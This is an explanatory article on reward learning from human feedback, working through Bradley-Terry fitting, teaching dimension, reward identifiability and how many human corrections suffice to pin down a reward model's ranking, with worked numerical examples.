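# How many human corrections fix a reward model: teaching dimension and the collusion-free condition

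## Reward models, corrections and the smallest teaching set

A reward model is a learned function that scores what an AI system does, such as answering a question or moving a robot across a table. Developers use one when they cannot write a formula for what they want but people can recognise it when they see it. They collect human judgements about pairs of outcomes, fit a function that agrees with those judgements, and then train the system to produce outcomes with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

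Since the system learns from the fitted function rather than directly from people, it matters whether their judgements were enough to determine that function. Two quite different functions may agree with every judgement, in which case the data don't determine which one training will produce. Teaching dimension, a measure from computational learning theory, is the smallest number of judgements that rules out every function but one, assuming someone who already knows the right function chooses them.

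### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Much of the method's modern form comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the clip they preferred. One neural network fitted a reward to these choices while another learned to act in ways that raised the predicted reward, and people then compared new clips of its behaviour. The simulated robot tasks used 700 human comparisons each. Across both domains, most tasks could be learned with between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time.

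Each comparison enters the fit through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. If r is the reward function, then for two outcomes a and b

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting means choosing the r that makes the recorded choices most probable, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on differences in reward.

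The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a hundred points to every score changes no prediction. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that in general no single reward function fits the data best, and that fixing the score of one reference answer makes the best fit unique. This removes the harmless freedom to shift every score equally, but it doesn't determine the score of an outcome that appears in no comparison, unless the form of the model links that score to the others.

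Scalar reward models "remain the standard reward interface", according to *Open Rubric System* (2026), although *CDRRM* (2026) reports a shift towards generative reward models, which write a critique or a chain of reasoning as part of the evaluation. The data sets have grown considerably since 2017. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models on 26 million preference pairs using only the Bradley-Terry objective.

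### What a correction is

A correction is one labelled comparison, in which the overseer records that one outcome is better than another that the system produced or proposed. Suppose an assistant drafts an email and the user rewrites the second paragraph before sending it. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that the user may have repaired only part of the draft, so the edited version shouldn't be treated as ideal. The edit does imply that the new version is better than the old one.

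The idea is older than language models. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012), a search engine user gives feedback by providing an improved result, which need not be the best one available. The idea also works on real corrections to a robot's movements. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) took 876 corrections made by 120 people and paired each corrected path with the path the robot had planned. Rewards fitted to those pairs were particularly good at recovering the person's intended goal, even though the method did not assume that the corrected path was optimal.

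Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supply the formal step. They treat human feedback as a choice from a set of options by someone who roughly maximises reward. When a person hands back an improved trajectory, the set has two members, the robot's version and the improved one, and the choice between them is a comparison. If the person makes no mistakes, it becomes a hard constraint:

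r(improved) ≥ r(original).

Any reward function that violates the constraint is out. (A physical push on a robot arm is a different matter in their scheme, because the person chose that push from among all possible pushes. It can carry more information, but only if the modeller guesses the set of options correctly.)

Once corrections are treated as constraints, learning theory applies to them directly. Each item is a pair of outcomes, and its label is either "the first is better" or "the second is better". Ignoring ties, every reward function assigns one of these labels to every pair, and learning theorists call such a rule a concept. Two reward functions that order every pair the same way count as the same concept, however much their scores differ.

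### Teaching sets and teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how many labelled examples a helpful teacher needs. In the vocabulary of rewards, their definitions run as follows. The pool is the set of comparisons the overseer is able to label. The reward class, their concept class, is the set of reward functions the learner could end up with. A reward function is consistent with some labels if it agrees with every one of them. A teaching set for a target is a set of labelled comparisons with which the target, and nothing else in the class, is consistent. The teaching dimension of a class C is then

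TD(C) = max over targets r in C of the size of the smallest teaching set for r.

The teacher finds the smallest set for each target, and may use a different set for each. The teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these sets. Goldman and Kearns also require each set to work for any learner that chooses a candidate consistent with the examples, to rule out coding tricks in which the choice of examples identifies the target regardless of their labels.

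*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) illustrates the definition with the integers from 1 to 10 and eleven thresholds. To apply the example to rewards, suppose the integers are prices in hundreds of dollars, and at each price a shopping assistant can either buy at once or ask its owner first. Buying at once always scores one half. Asking first scores 1 if the price is at or above a threshold θ, and 0 if it is below. θ is an integer from 1 (always ask) to 11 (never ask), so the reward class has eleven members. The pool has ten comparisons, one for each price.

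Suppose the owner's threshold is 9. She labels buying as better at a price of 8 and asking as better at 9. The first label eliminates every threshold up to 8, and the second eliminates 10 and 11, so only 9 remains. No single label could have eliminated all the others. The same method works for every threshold from 2 to 10. One label is enough at the extremes, because asking is better at the lowest price only if θ = 1, and buying is better at the highest price only if θ = 11. The teaching dimension is therefore 2.

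The finite pool matters because, as Liu and Zhu observe, no finite set of labels leaves a single threshold when prices and thresholds can be any real number. Infinitely many thresholds fit between the two closest prices with opposite labels. The teacher must then either accept an answer within some tolerance or know more about how the learner chooses among the remaining thresholds.

### Random, chosen and taught labels

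Two labels is very few. How many would the owner need if she did not pick the comparisons herself?

If the ten prices come up at random, with repeats, the learner cannot settle on 9 until it has seen labels for both 8 and 9. The first of these to appear takes five draws on average and the other takes ten more, so the learner needs fifteen labels on average. A learner that chooses its own questions can start in the middle and halve the candidates each time. It needs up to four questions, compared with two labels from the teacher, because there are eleven candidates and three yes-or-no answers can separate at most eight.

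The differences in label count grow quickly as the required precision increases. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) considers a threshold anywhere between 0 and 1 that the learner must locate to within 0.001. After n random examples, the threshold could still lie anywhere in an interval of roughly 1/n, so the learner needs about 1,000 labels. A learner that chooses its own questions by binary search needs about 10. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples at any precision, one just below the threshold and one just above. In general, for a tolerance of ε, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels with random examples and log(1/ε) when it chooses the questions. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses this speed-up as its standard illustration.

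Goldman and Kearns prove that, in the worst case, a learner must ask at least as many questions as the teaching dimension. If the answers identify the target, then the questions and their answers form a teaching set, which must be at least as large as the smallest teaching set for that target.

This only works if the teacher knows the target. Zhu and colleagues reply that a person can know exactly how a model ought to behave without being able to express it as parameters, which is a fair description of many overseers. But a weaker overseer can tell which of two outcomes is better once she sees them, without knowing where her own threshold lies. She can't construct the pair at 8 and 9 and can only answer questions, so the relevant figure for her is the one for binary search.

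In large-scale practice, labels are somewhere between random and chosen. Liu and colleagues, for instance, looked for new pairs resembling those their current reward model got wrong. Comparing their 26 million pairs with a teaching dimension of 2 doesn't show that almost all the labels were wasted. Their reward class is everything that a network with up to eight billion parameters can express, and nobody has computed the smallest teaching set for such a class.

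### How one extra candidate ruins the count

Goldman and Kearns immediately found an awkward property of the teaching dimension. Suppose a system has a default action in each of m situations, and the overseer knows that the default is wrong in exactly one of them. There are m candidate rewards, one for each possible exception. A single correction is enough to teach any of them, because pointing out the exception rules out every other candidate.

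We add one more candidate, under which the default is better in every situation. With four situations, the class looks like this, where + means the alternative is better and − means the default is better.

| Candidate | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 | Fewest labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception in 1 | + | − | − | − | 1 |
| Exception in 2 | − | + | − | − | 1 |
| Exception in 3 | − | − | + | − | 1 |
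| Exception in 4 | − | − | − | + | 1 |
| No exception | − | − | − | − | 4 |

The first four rows need as many labels as before. The last row needs four, because each minus sign eliminates only the candidate whose exception is in that situation. With 10,000 situations, the overseer would have to label all 10,000 to convey that nothing is wrong. No class of that size can require more labels, since a teacher never needs more than one for each rival candidate.

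This is partly an artefact of taking the maximum. The average number of corrections over all the candidates is 2m/(m + 1), which is always below two. Goldman and Kearns list it as an undesirable feature of their model that some intuitively easy concepts come out as extremely hard to teach. They also show that whenever the teaching dimension is one less than the number of candidates, removing one particular candidate brings it down to 1. But an overseer whose actual target is the bottom row still needs m corrections, and "the default is fine" is an ordinary thing to want to teach.

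The number of corrections a target needs therefore depends on both the target and what else the learner might have concluded.

### Why VC dimension does not help

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure in learning theory of how rich a class is, does not determine the number of corrections needed. It is the size of the largest set of items that the class can label in every possible way. For the price thresholds it is 1, because any one price can go either way, but no threshold makes asking better at a low price and buying better at a higher one. For the table above it is also 1, because no candidate has two plus signs. Yet the teaching dimension is 2 for the thresholds and m for the table.

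The teaching dimension can also be smaller than the VC dimension. Goldman and Kearns build a class in which, for example, eight candidates label eleven comparisons. Each candidate gives a plus to a different one of the first eight comparisons and a minus to the other seven. The candidates' labels on the last three comparisons are the numbers 0 to 7 in binary. These cover all eight possible patterns, so the VC dimension is 3. The teaching dimension is only 1, because the single plus among a candidate's first eight labels identifies it. With 1,024 candidates, the VC dimension would be 10 and the teaching dimension would still be 1.

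The two numbers differ because they apply to different standards of success. VC dimension governs how many random examples a learner needs to be approximately right. By that standard, a candidate that differs from the target on one comparison in 10,000 is a negligible error, but exact identification requires the teacher to provide a label that rules it out. Goldman and Kearns prove an upper bound that involves the VC dimension d, TD(C) ≤ d + |C| − 2^d, where |C| is the number of candidates. For the class with the extra candidate, this gives 1 + (m + 1) − 2 = m, which is exactly right, but the dependence on m comes entirely from |C|.

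The count stays low when the rule has a structure that lets one label eliminate many rivals. Suppose an outcome beats the default only if it has every feature on some checklist. Goldman and Kearns show that a checklist of r features takes at most r + 1 examples, however many irrelevant features there are. One example is an outcome that has only the required features and beats the default. The other r are outcomes that each lack one required feature and lose to the default. If the rule is instead that each of d quantities must lie within a range, 2 + 2d examples are enough, or 22 for ten quantities. But *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) proves that for rules built freely out of "and" and "or", the teaching dimension can grow exponentially, even when the rule is short.

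All of these counts assume a learner that discards a candidate if and only if a label contradicts it. It is not obvious that a neural network fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss works this way, and it is even less obvious for a network whose behaviour influences which comparisons the overseer sees. An overseer who wants to fix a reward model therefore needs to know how few corrections suffice for her target and what must be true of the learner for that number to hold.

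## Deciding what the corrections must settle

So far the target has been a way of ordering pairs of outcomes. An overseer may want more, such as the actual scores, or less, such as good behaviour in one particular place. Her target determines how many corrections she needs and whether corrections can be enough at all.

Suppose a system can bring about three outcomes, A, B and C, which the overseer scores 0, 1 and 3. The table lists four possible targets, from strictest to loosest. The last column gives a different set of scores that would also satisfy her.

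| Target | What must come out right | Other scores for A, B, C that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values | Every score | None |
| Reward up to changes that never affect a choice | Every choice, including choices between gambles | 10, 12, 16 |
| Ranking of the pool | The label on every comparison in the pool | 0, 2, 3 |
| Best policy in one environment | What the system does there | 1, 0, 3 |

Doubling the scores and adding ten gives 10, 12 and 16, which changes no choices. The scores 0, 2 and 3 keep the same order but change the choice between B and a coin flip between A and C. The coin flip is worth 1.5 on average, so it is better than B if B scores 1 and worse if B scores 2. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The last row suits a system that can always obtain C, since it would never choose A or B.

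Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for whether a type of feedback is enough for an intended use. If any two rewards that would produce the same feedback, even in unlimited amounts, always lead to the same result in that use, the remaining ambiguity is harmless. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes the same approach. It first describes the rewards that comparisons can't distinguish, then examines which guarantees still hold.

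### What comparisons leave open

An overseer who never makes a mistake labels C better than B whether their scores are 3 and 1 or 3,000 and 1,000, so no number of such labels can distinguish the two sets of scores. Liu and Zhu define the teaching dimension of a target as infinite if it has no teaching set. A reward's exact values therefore have an infinite teaching dimension in any class that also contains the reward's double, which produces the same labels.

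Mistakes help here because how often people make them depends on the scale of the rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two outcomes are one point apart, doubling the scores raises the chance of picking the better one from about 73% to about 88%, a difference anyone could see by asking the same question hundreds of times. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the fitted reward approaches the true one up to an added constant. But Skalse and colleagues stress that this kind of result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. It is also of little use to an overseer who corrects each thing once.

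Whether the scale matters depends on the training method. Developers of language models usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, gives the best policy under that penalty. The probability of answer y to prompt x is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

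where π_ref is the original model and β is the strength of the penalty. Only the ratio r/β appears, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. The scale is therefore harmless for a system that simply takes the highest-scoring option, but not for one that developers train with a fixed β.

Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities of comparisons between those answers. For example, if two answers to a tax question score 2 and 1, raising the scores to 102 and 101 leaves the probability of preferring the first answer the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* shows that the best policy doesn't change either. The constant can differ between prompts, so fixing the score of one reference answer determines the constant only for that answer's prompt, unless the form of the reward links the prompts.

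These constants do cause trouble when developers combine several reward models, for example by taking the lowest score any of them gives. If one model's constant for a prompt is a hundred points below the others, that model will usually give the lowest score for every answer. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) removes the problem by adding a small penalty during fitting that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

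The pool can also leave other things undetermined. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons determine the weights only in directions that affect differences in reward. For example, if the two answers in every pair have the same length, the weight on length could be anything.

Even a complete ranking of outcomes may not determine the best policy. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one with equal chances of a loss worth −10 and a win. The risky action averages 0.5 if the win is worth 11, so the system should take it, but −0.5 if the win is worth 9, so it should not. In both cases, people answering without noise rank the win above the safe outcome and the safe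 outcome above the loss. The third target in the table therefore guarantees the fourth only when no outcomes depend on chance or when the pool includes the gambles themselves. In this example, a single comparison between the safe outcome and the gamble would be enough.

### Moving reward between steps

Tasks with several steps also allow potential shaping, which moves reward between steps. Suppose an assistant earns 0 for writing a report and 10 for sending it. A different reward gives 4 for writing and 6 for sending, and takes the 4 back if the assistant abandons the report. Every complete run has the same total under both rewards.

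In general, someone attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s of the task and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. In the example it is 1. The potential is 4 once the report exists and 0 at the start and the end. When the shaping terms are summed over a run, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. Shaping never changes which policies are best, a 1999 result that Skalse and colleagues build on.

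They work out which kinds of feedback leave the potential undetermined:

- Comparisons of complete runs leave it open, as long as every starting state has the same potential.
- Comparisons of fragments can settle it. An overseer who compares writing the report with doing nothing can distinguish a reward of 4 from a reward of 0. With Bradley-Terry noise and unlimited comparisons of fragments of any length, only the rewards for impossible moves remain open.
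- Comparisons of fragments without noise always leave at least the scale open.
- Watching an expert who usually picks the better actions leaves it open. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that going further requires either restricting the form of the reward or fixing the potential by convention.

The same freedom exists inside a single answer from a language model. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats each token, a word or part of a word, as a separate action. The two answers in a comparison start from the same prompt and run to the end, so shaping the token rewards doesn't change which answer scores higher. Corrections to whole answers therefore don't settle how much each token contributed to the score. This matters only if someone wants to use the rewards for individual tokens.

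### Real-valued weights

Suppose the overseer wants to teach only the ratio between two weights, not the scale or the potential. An answer's reward is w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × brevity, where both weights are positive and her ratio w₁/w₂ is 2. She labels one answer as better because it gains a point of accuracy and loses one point of brevity, so the ratio must be above 1. She labels another as worse because it gains a point of accuracy but loses three points of brevity, so the ratio must be below 3.

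As with the real-valued price thresholds, more labels narrow the interval but never reduce it to a single ratio. The teaching dimension is therefore infinite for a learner that keeps every consistent reward, even though the scale no longer matters. Only a label of "exactly equal" would give an equation instead of an inequality, and corrections never include that label.

With a finite pool, a finite number of corrections is enough because they only have to settle the labels in the pool, not the exact ratio. Suppose the pool contains four trades, each of which gains one point of accuracy and gives up one, three, five or seven points of brevity. Every ratio between 1 and 3 gives the same four labels, so these ratios count as a single member of the reward class. If the overseer accepts losing one point of brevity and refuses to lose three, those two labels also settle the other trades, because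 anyone who refuses to give up three points will refuse to give up five or seven. She never has to give more than n labels for a pool of n comparisons, since she could label them all. But her labels can leave trades outside the pool unsettled, such as giving up two and a half points of brevity for one of accuracy.

The other way to get a finite count is to tolerate some error. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to teach a reward through demonstrations and measure the error by its effect on behaviour:

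Loss = w* · (μ_π* − μ_π̂) ≤ ε.

Here w* is the vector of true weights, π* is the best policy under them, and π̂ is the best policy under the learner's final weights. For each policy, μ is the expected total of each feature, with later steps discounted. The loss is therefore how much less true reward π̂ is expected to earn than π*. This loss is small when the learner's weights are close to w*, so an overseer who can choose her comparisons freely can bring it below any positive ε with a finite number of them.

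An earlier method measured the volume of the set of weights not yet ruled out, and Brown and Niekum show why this is unsafe. With three weights, a single equation restricts the rewards to a plane, which has zero volume even though the rewards on it may lead to quite different policies.

### Rewards that share a best policy

If the overseer only cares about behaviour in one environment, she can accept a whole set of rewards. Brown and Niekum call the set of rewards under which a policy π is optimal its behavioural equivalence class. If φ(s) lists the features of state s, then

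BEC(π) = {w : π is optimal for the reward w · φ(s)}.

They write this set as a list of linear inequalities. For every state s, every best action a in that state, and every alternative b,

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0,

where μ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of each feature after taking action a in s and following π from then on. In other words, switching to b for one step never pays. A correction gives an inequality of the same form, with the features of the improved outcome in place of μ(s, a) and those of the original in place of μ(s, b). The corrections are sufficient once their inequalities imply everything on the list.

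Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a small grid of white and grey cells, where the best policy detours around the grey cells. Suppose the direct route crosses one grey cell and the detour crosses three white ones. Without discounting, the detour is at least as good if 3w_white ≥ w_grey, where w_white and w_grey are the rewards for crossing a cell of each colour. If w_white is −1, setting w_grey to −4 or −400 leads to the same behaviour, so the overseer has no reason to use corrections to tell those two values apart.

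The reward that is zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities, because it makes every policy optimal. Brown and Niekum exclude it by assuming that the learner doesn't choose a constant reward if another one fits. They then state that every other reward in the class gives zero loss. This claim seems to need a qualification for ties. If the penalty for a grey cell is exactly 3 points, the two routes tie and the inequality still holds, but a learner that breaks the tie the wrong way will cross the grey cell. An overseer should therefore want the inequalities between best and inferior actions to be strict.

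The equivalence class applies only to the environment it was computed for. Suppose an action leads to one of two places with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for the first place and 0 for the second average 5, and so do rewards of 0 and 10. If the first place later comes up nine times in ten, the averages become 9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward that is correct only up to such swaps is essentially unconstrained wherever the probabilities change. An overseer who expects the system to operate in a different environment therefore needs a stricter target.

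### What people judge when they compare two paths

All of this assumes a rule for how people turn rewards into labels. The usual rule is that they compare the reward collected during each clip, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. They propose that people instead judge how far each path departs from the best decisions, and they call this quantity regret:

regret(path) = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)],

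with the sum running over the steps of the path. V*(s) is the expected total reward from state s if every later decision is the best one, and Q*(s, a) is the same total if the first action is a. Both rules use the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry model, one with differences in summed reward and the other with differences in regret.

Suppose a delivery van loses a point for every step until it reaches its destination. One clip shows the van taking two steps towards the destination, and another shows it taking two steps directly away. The van collects −2 in both clips, so someone who judges by summed reward has no preference. But the first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the van has wasted two steps and needs two more to retrace them.

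Whether comparisons identify the best policies depends on which rule people follow when comparing. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify them, with or without noise. Paths made up entirely of best actions have zero regret and every other path has more, so the top of the ranking shows exactly which actions are best. In the gamble described earlier, a person who judges by regret prefers the risky action when a win is worth 11, even after seeing it lose, and the safe action when a win is worth 9, so one label is enough to tell the two rewards apart.

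Summed reward fails in that gamble if there is no noise, and in some tasks it fails even with noise. If the van's reward per step changes from −1 to +1, two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so every preference stays the same, but the van now does best by never arriving. This is consistent with the result of Skalse and colleagues that noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward, because they allow fragments of unequal length. Comparing a two-step clip with a three-step clip would reveal the sign of the reward per step.

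Knox and colleagues also tested which rule fits real people better. They taught the van's rewards to participants recruited online and kept 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. Regret fit better, with an average prediction error (cross-entropy) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Neither rule fit closely, since regret typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57% and summed reward about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. With large training sets, both rules led to near-optimal policies in this task.

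The two rules give the same result when both paths start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness. Most language model training treats a whole answer as one decision, so the choice of rule makes little difference. The choice matters when a correction covers only part of a longer course of action, because the same label eliminates different rewards depending on what the overseer was judging.

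In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues later tried to make people's preferences fit the assumed rule. Showing people each path's summed reward or regret shifted their preferences towards the quantity shown, but this requires already knowing the reward. Changing the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" significantly shifted preferences towards summed reward, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly shift them towards regret in the same task.

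Training people to calculate either summed reward or regret made them follow the corresponding rule more closely, with ten people in each group. Yet the rewards learned from people trained on summed reward performed worse than those learned from the untrained group. The researchers attribute this to the summed-reward rule's failure to identify the reward. When people moved to a new task after training, those trained on summed reward still followed that rule more closely than an untrained group did. Training on regret had no such effect, perhaps because the calculation tired people out, although untrained people already followed the regret rule fairly closely.

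## Counting corrections when the learner keeps every consistent reward

An overseer can calculate exactly how many corrections she needs to teach the ranking of a finite pool if the reward is a weighted sum of features and the learner discards a reward only when a label contradicts it. Each comparison then cuts through the space of possible weights, and she needs one correction for each cut that borders the region containing her weights.

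### Comparisons as cuts

Suppose an assistant's answers differ in accuracy, brevity and warmth, and the reward is

r = accuracy + x × brevity + y × warmth.

The overseer sets the scale by fixing the weight on accuracy at 1. She can do this only because she knows that accuracy is good. The other two weights, x and y, are the coordinates of a point in a plane.

Now compare two answers, one of which has two more points of accuracy and one less point of brevity. Its reward is higher by 2 − x, so it is better if x is below 2 and worse if x is above 2. The line x = 2 divides the plane in two, and her label says which side her weights are on. With any number of features, if φ(a) lists the features of outcome a and w lists the weights, a noise-free label that a is better than b means

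w · (φ(a) − φ(b)) > 0.

The weights at which a and b tie form a hyperplane, which is a line when two weights are free and a plane when three are.

The lines for all the comparisons in the pool divide the plane into regions. Two points share a region exactly when they give every comparison the same label, so each region is one member of the reward class. Teaching the ranking of the pool therefore means singling out one region.

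### Why the sides are the smallest teaching set

The smallest teaching set for a region consists of the comparisons whose lines form the region's sides. To prove this, we need to show that these comparisons are enough and that the overseer can't leave any out.

To see that they are enough, take any point q in another region. Draw a straight path to q from a point p inside the target region, choosing p so that the path avoids the corners. The path leaves the target region by crossing one of its sides. Since a straight path can't cross the same straight line twice, q is on the wrong side of that line and is inconsistent with that side's label.

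The overseer can't leave out the comparison for any side of the target's region. A step across one side, away from the corners, crosses only that line, so the neighbouring region gives every other comparison in the pool the same label as the target does. If she omits the comparison for that side, the neighbouring region will still be consistent with her labels even if she labels all the others.

The same proof works with more weights if flat faces replace the sides. It also shows that the smallest teaching set is unique, unless two comparisons in the pool produce the same line. The second half of the proof explains why "no exception" took m corrections in the earlier example. That candidate had m neighbours, each differing from it on a single comparison.

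### Ten comparisons and three weights

Suppose the pool contains ten comparisons between answers that differ in accuracy, brevity and warmth, and that their lines are in general position, meaning no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. We can count the regions by drawing the lines one at a time. Each new line crosses all the earlier ones, so the k-th line is cut into k pieces, and each piece splits a region in two. Starting from one region, the ten lines produce 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions.

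Nine crossings divide each of the ten lines into ten pieces, making 100 pieces in total. Each piece is a side of the two regions it separates, so the 56 regions have 200 sides, and the average number of corrections is 200/56, or about 3.57.

Kumar, Singla and colleagues (2020), in *Average-case Complexity of Teaching Convex Polytopes via Halfspace Queries*, give the general count. With n comparisons in general position and d free weights,

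regions = Σ C(n, i), for i from 0 to d

faces = n × Σ C(n − 1, i), for i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. They prove that the average number of corrections grows in proportion to d and does not keep growing with n. There is a short way to see why it stays bounded. Because n × C(n − 1, i − 1) equals i × C(n, i), the average is

2 × Σ i·C(n, i) / Σ C(n, i), for i from 0 to d.

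The average number of corrections is twice a weighted average of the numbers from 0 to d, so it can't exceed 2d. With two free weights, it stays below four even if the pool contains a million comparisons. The price thresholds from earlier are the case d = 1. Ten cuts give eleven regions with 20 sides in total, or about 1.8 corrections on average. This matches the earlier count, where nine thresholds need two labels and two need one.

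The worst case is very different. Kumar and colleagues mark n points on an arc of a circle and draw the tangent at each one. The region on the circle's side of all the tangents has every one of them as a side, because each tangent touches the circle at a point that no other tangent reaches. With ten comparisons this region has ten sides, so an overseer whose weights fall there has to label the whole pool, and the teaching dimension is 10. The average is still 3.57, since the other 55 regions share the remaining 190 sides. (The count of ten assumes a learner that reads nothing into the teacher's choice of comparisons. A learner that does can need fewer, even under the collusion-free condition.)

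The average can mislead because it gives a tiny sliver of the plane the same weight as a region that covers a quarter of it, and overseers don't pick their values at random from a list of regions. An overseer who knows her weights can count the sides of her own region instead.

Without the teacher's knowledge, a learner that chooses its own questions needs at least 5.8 questions on average if all 56 regions are equally likely, because log₂ 56 is about 5.8. Kumar and colleagues analyse a simple strategy in which such a learner goes through the comparisons in random order and asks only about those whose labels don't already follow from earlier answers. It asks on the order of d log n questions on average, while a learner that receives labels at random needs on the order of n labels.

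Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, ran simulations with 10 to 30 features to measure how many fewer comparisons are needed when the teacher chooses them. The learner's best strategy is still to halve the remaining candidates with each question, but a teacher who knows the target can sometimes eliminate three quarters of them with one comparison. The simulations measured alignment, the average cosine between the learner's candidate weights and the true ones, rather than exact identification. Reaching an alignment of 0.8 took about 1.6 comparisons per feature when the learner chose them and 0.8 when the teacher did, or roughly 32 and 16 comparisons with 20 features.

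That teacher had two advantages that a real overseer may lack. It always had exact information about what the learner had already inferred, and it could use any direction in weight space as a comparison, even if no pair of real outcomes could produce it. When four teachers took turns without access to one another's comparisons, the number of comparisons needed rose to about 1.1 per feature. Mirenzi and Admoni also ran a study with 101 people, but they did not analyse the conditions in which the learner chose the questions, so the evidence for the factor of two comes only from simulation.

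### Ranking eight outcomes

Sometimes the outcomes share no useful features, and each has its own score. Suppose the overseer wants to teach a ranking of eight drafts, A to H, with A the best. There are 28 pairs and 8! = 40,320 possible rankings.

She needs seven corrections: A over B, B over C, and so on down to G over H. These are enough because the other 21 labels follow from them. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. She can't drop any of the seven, because swapping two neighbours in the ranking, such as C and D, changes only that pair's label. Every ranking is a region with exactly seven faces, so the average and the teaching dimension are both 7. The proof about faces doesn't require the hyperplanes to be in general position, and here they aren't, since any weights that tie A with B and B with C must also tie A with C.

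A learner that sorts the drafts by asking questions needs at least 16 questions in the worst case, because 15 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 32,768 rankings. Inserting each draft into a sorted list by binary search takes at most 17. If the pairs come up in random order without repeats, the learner must wait for the last of the seven adjacent pairs, which on average is the 25th of the 28. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, find more generally that a learner needs almost all of the pairs when they are picked at random.

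Of course, an overseer who already knows the full ranking can just write it down. A ranked list contains the seven adjacent comparisons.

Shared features reduce the count further. Jamieson and Nowak study items at known positions in a space, where the person prefers items closer to an unknown ideal point. Suppose the assistant is ranking eight cafés on a map by their distance from wherever the user would like to be. Each comparison of two cafés shows which side of the line halfway between them her preferred spot is on. By the formulas that Kumar and colleagues give for this case, only 351 of the 40,320 rankings are possible, and the average number of corrections falls from 7 to about 3.5.

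### Finding the set for a real pool

Real pools are rarely in general position, but the overseer can still find the sides of her region by computer. Suppose her weights are x = 1 for brevity and y = 2 for warmth, and the pool contains five comparisons. In each one, she judges whether a revised answer is better than the original.

| Change in the revised answer | Label | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
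| 2 more accuracy, 1 less brevity | Better | x < 2 |
| 1 more accuracy, 2 less brevity | Worse | x > ½ |
| 3 more accuracy, 1 less warmth | Better | y < 3 |
| 1 more accuracy, 1 less warmth | Worse | y > 1 |
| 6 more accuracy, 1 less brevity, 1 less warmth | Better | x + y < 6 |

She turns each label into an inequality, shown in the last column, then tests each inequality by removing it and checking how far the others let the weights go. Without the last row, x + y can be at most 5, which is already below 6, so the last label follows from the others and she can drop it. Without the first row, x could rise almost to 5, so she has to keep that one. The other three are also necessary, so she needs four corrections.

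Each test is a linear programme, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly even with many variables. Brown and Niekum scale all the inequalities to the same length, delete duplicates, and then go through the list once, removing each redundant inequality as soon as they find it. A pool of n comparisons therefore takes at most n linear programmes. If each correction gives one inequality, the corrections left after this pass are the smallest teaching set. That set is unique, so there is no need to search through combinations of corrections.

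The procedure needs the label of every comparison in the pool, so it saves work only if the overseer can compute those labels from weights she already knows. If she has to judge each pair herself, she learns which labels mattered only after labeling every pair.

### Feedback that carries several inequalities

A demonstration carries more information than a correction because it shows the best action in some situation, which implies that this action beats every alternative. With five possible actions, one demonstration gives four inequalities. The teacher wants the fewest demonstrations that together include every face of the target region. This is the set cover problem, and the usual shortcut is a greedy method that picks the demonstration covering the most faces, then the one covering the most remaining faces, and so on.

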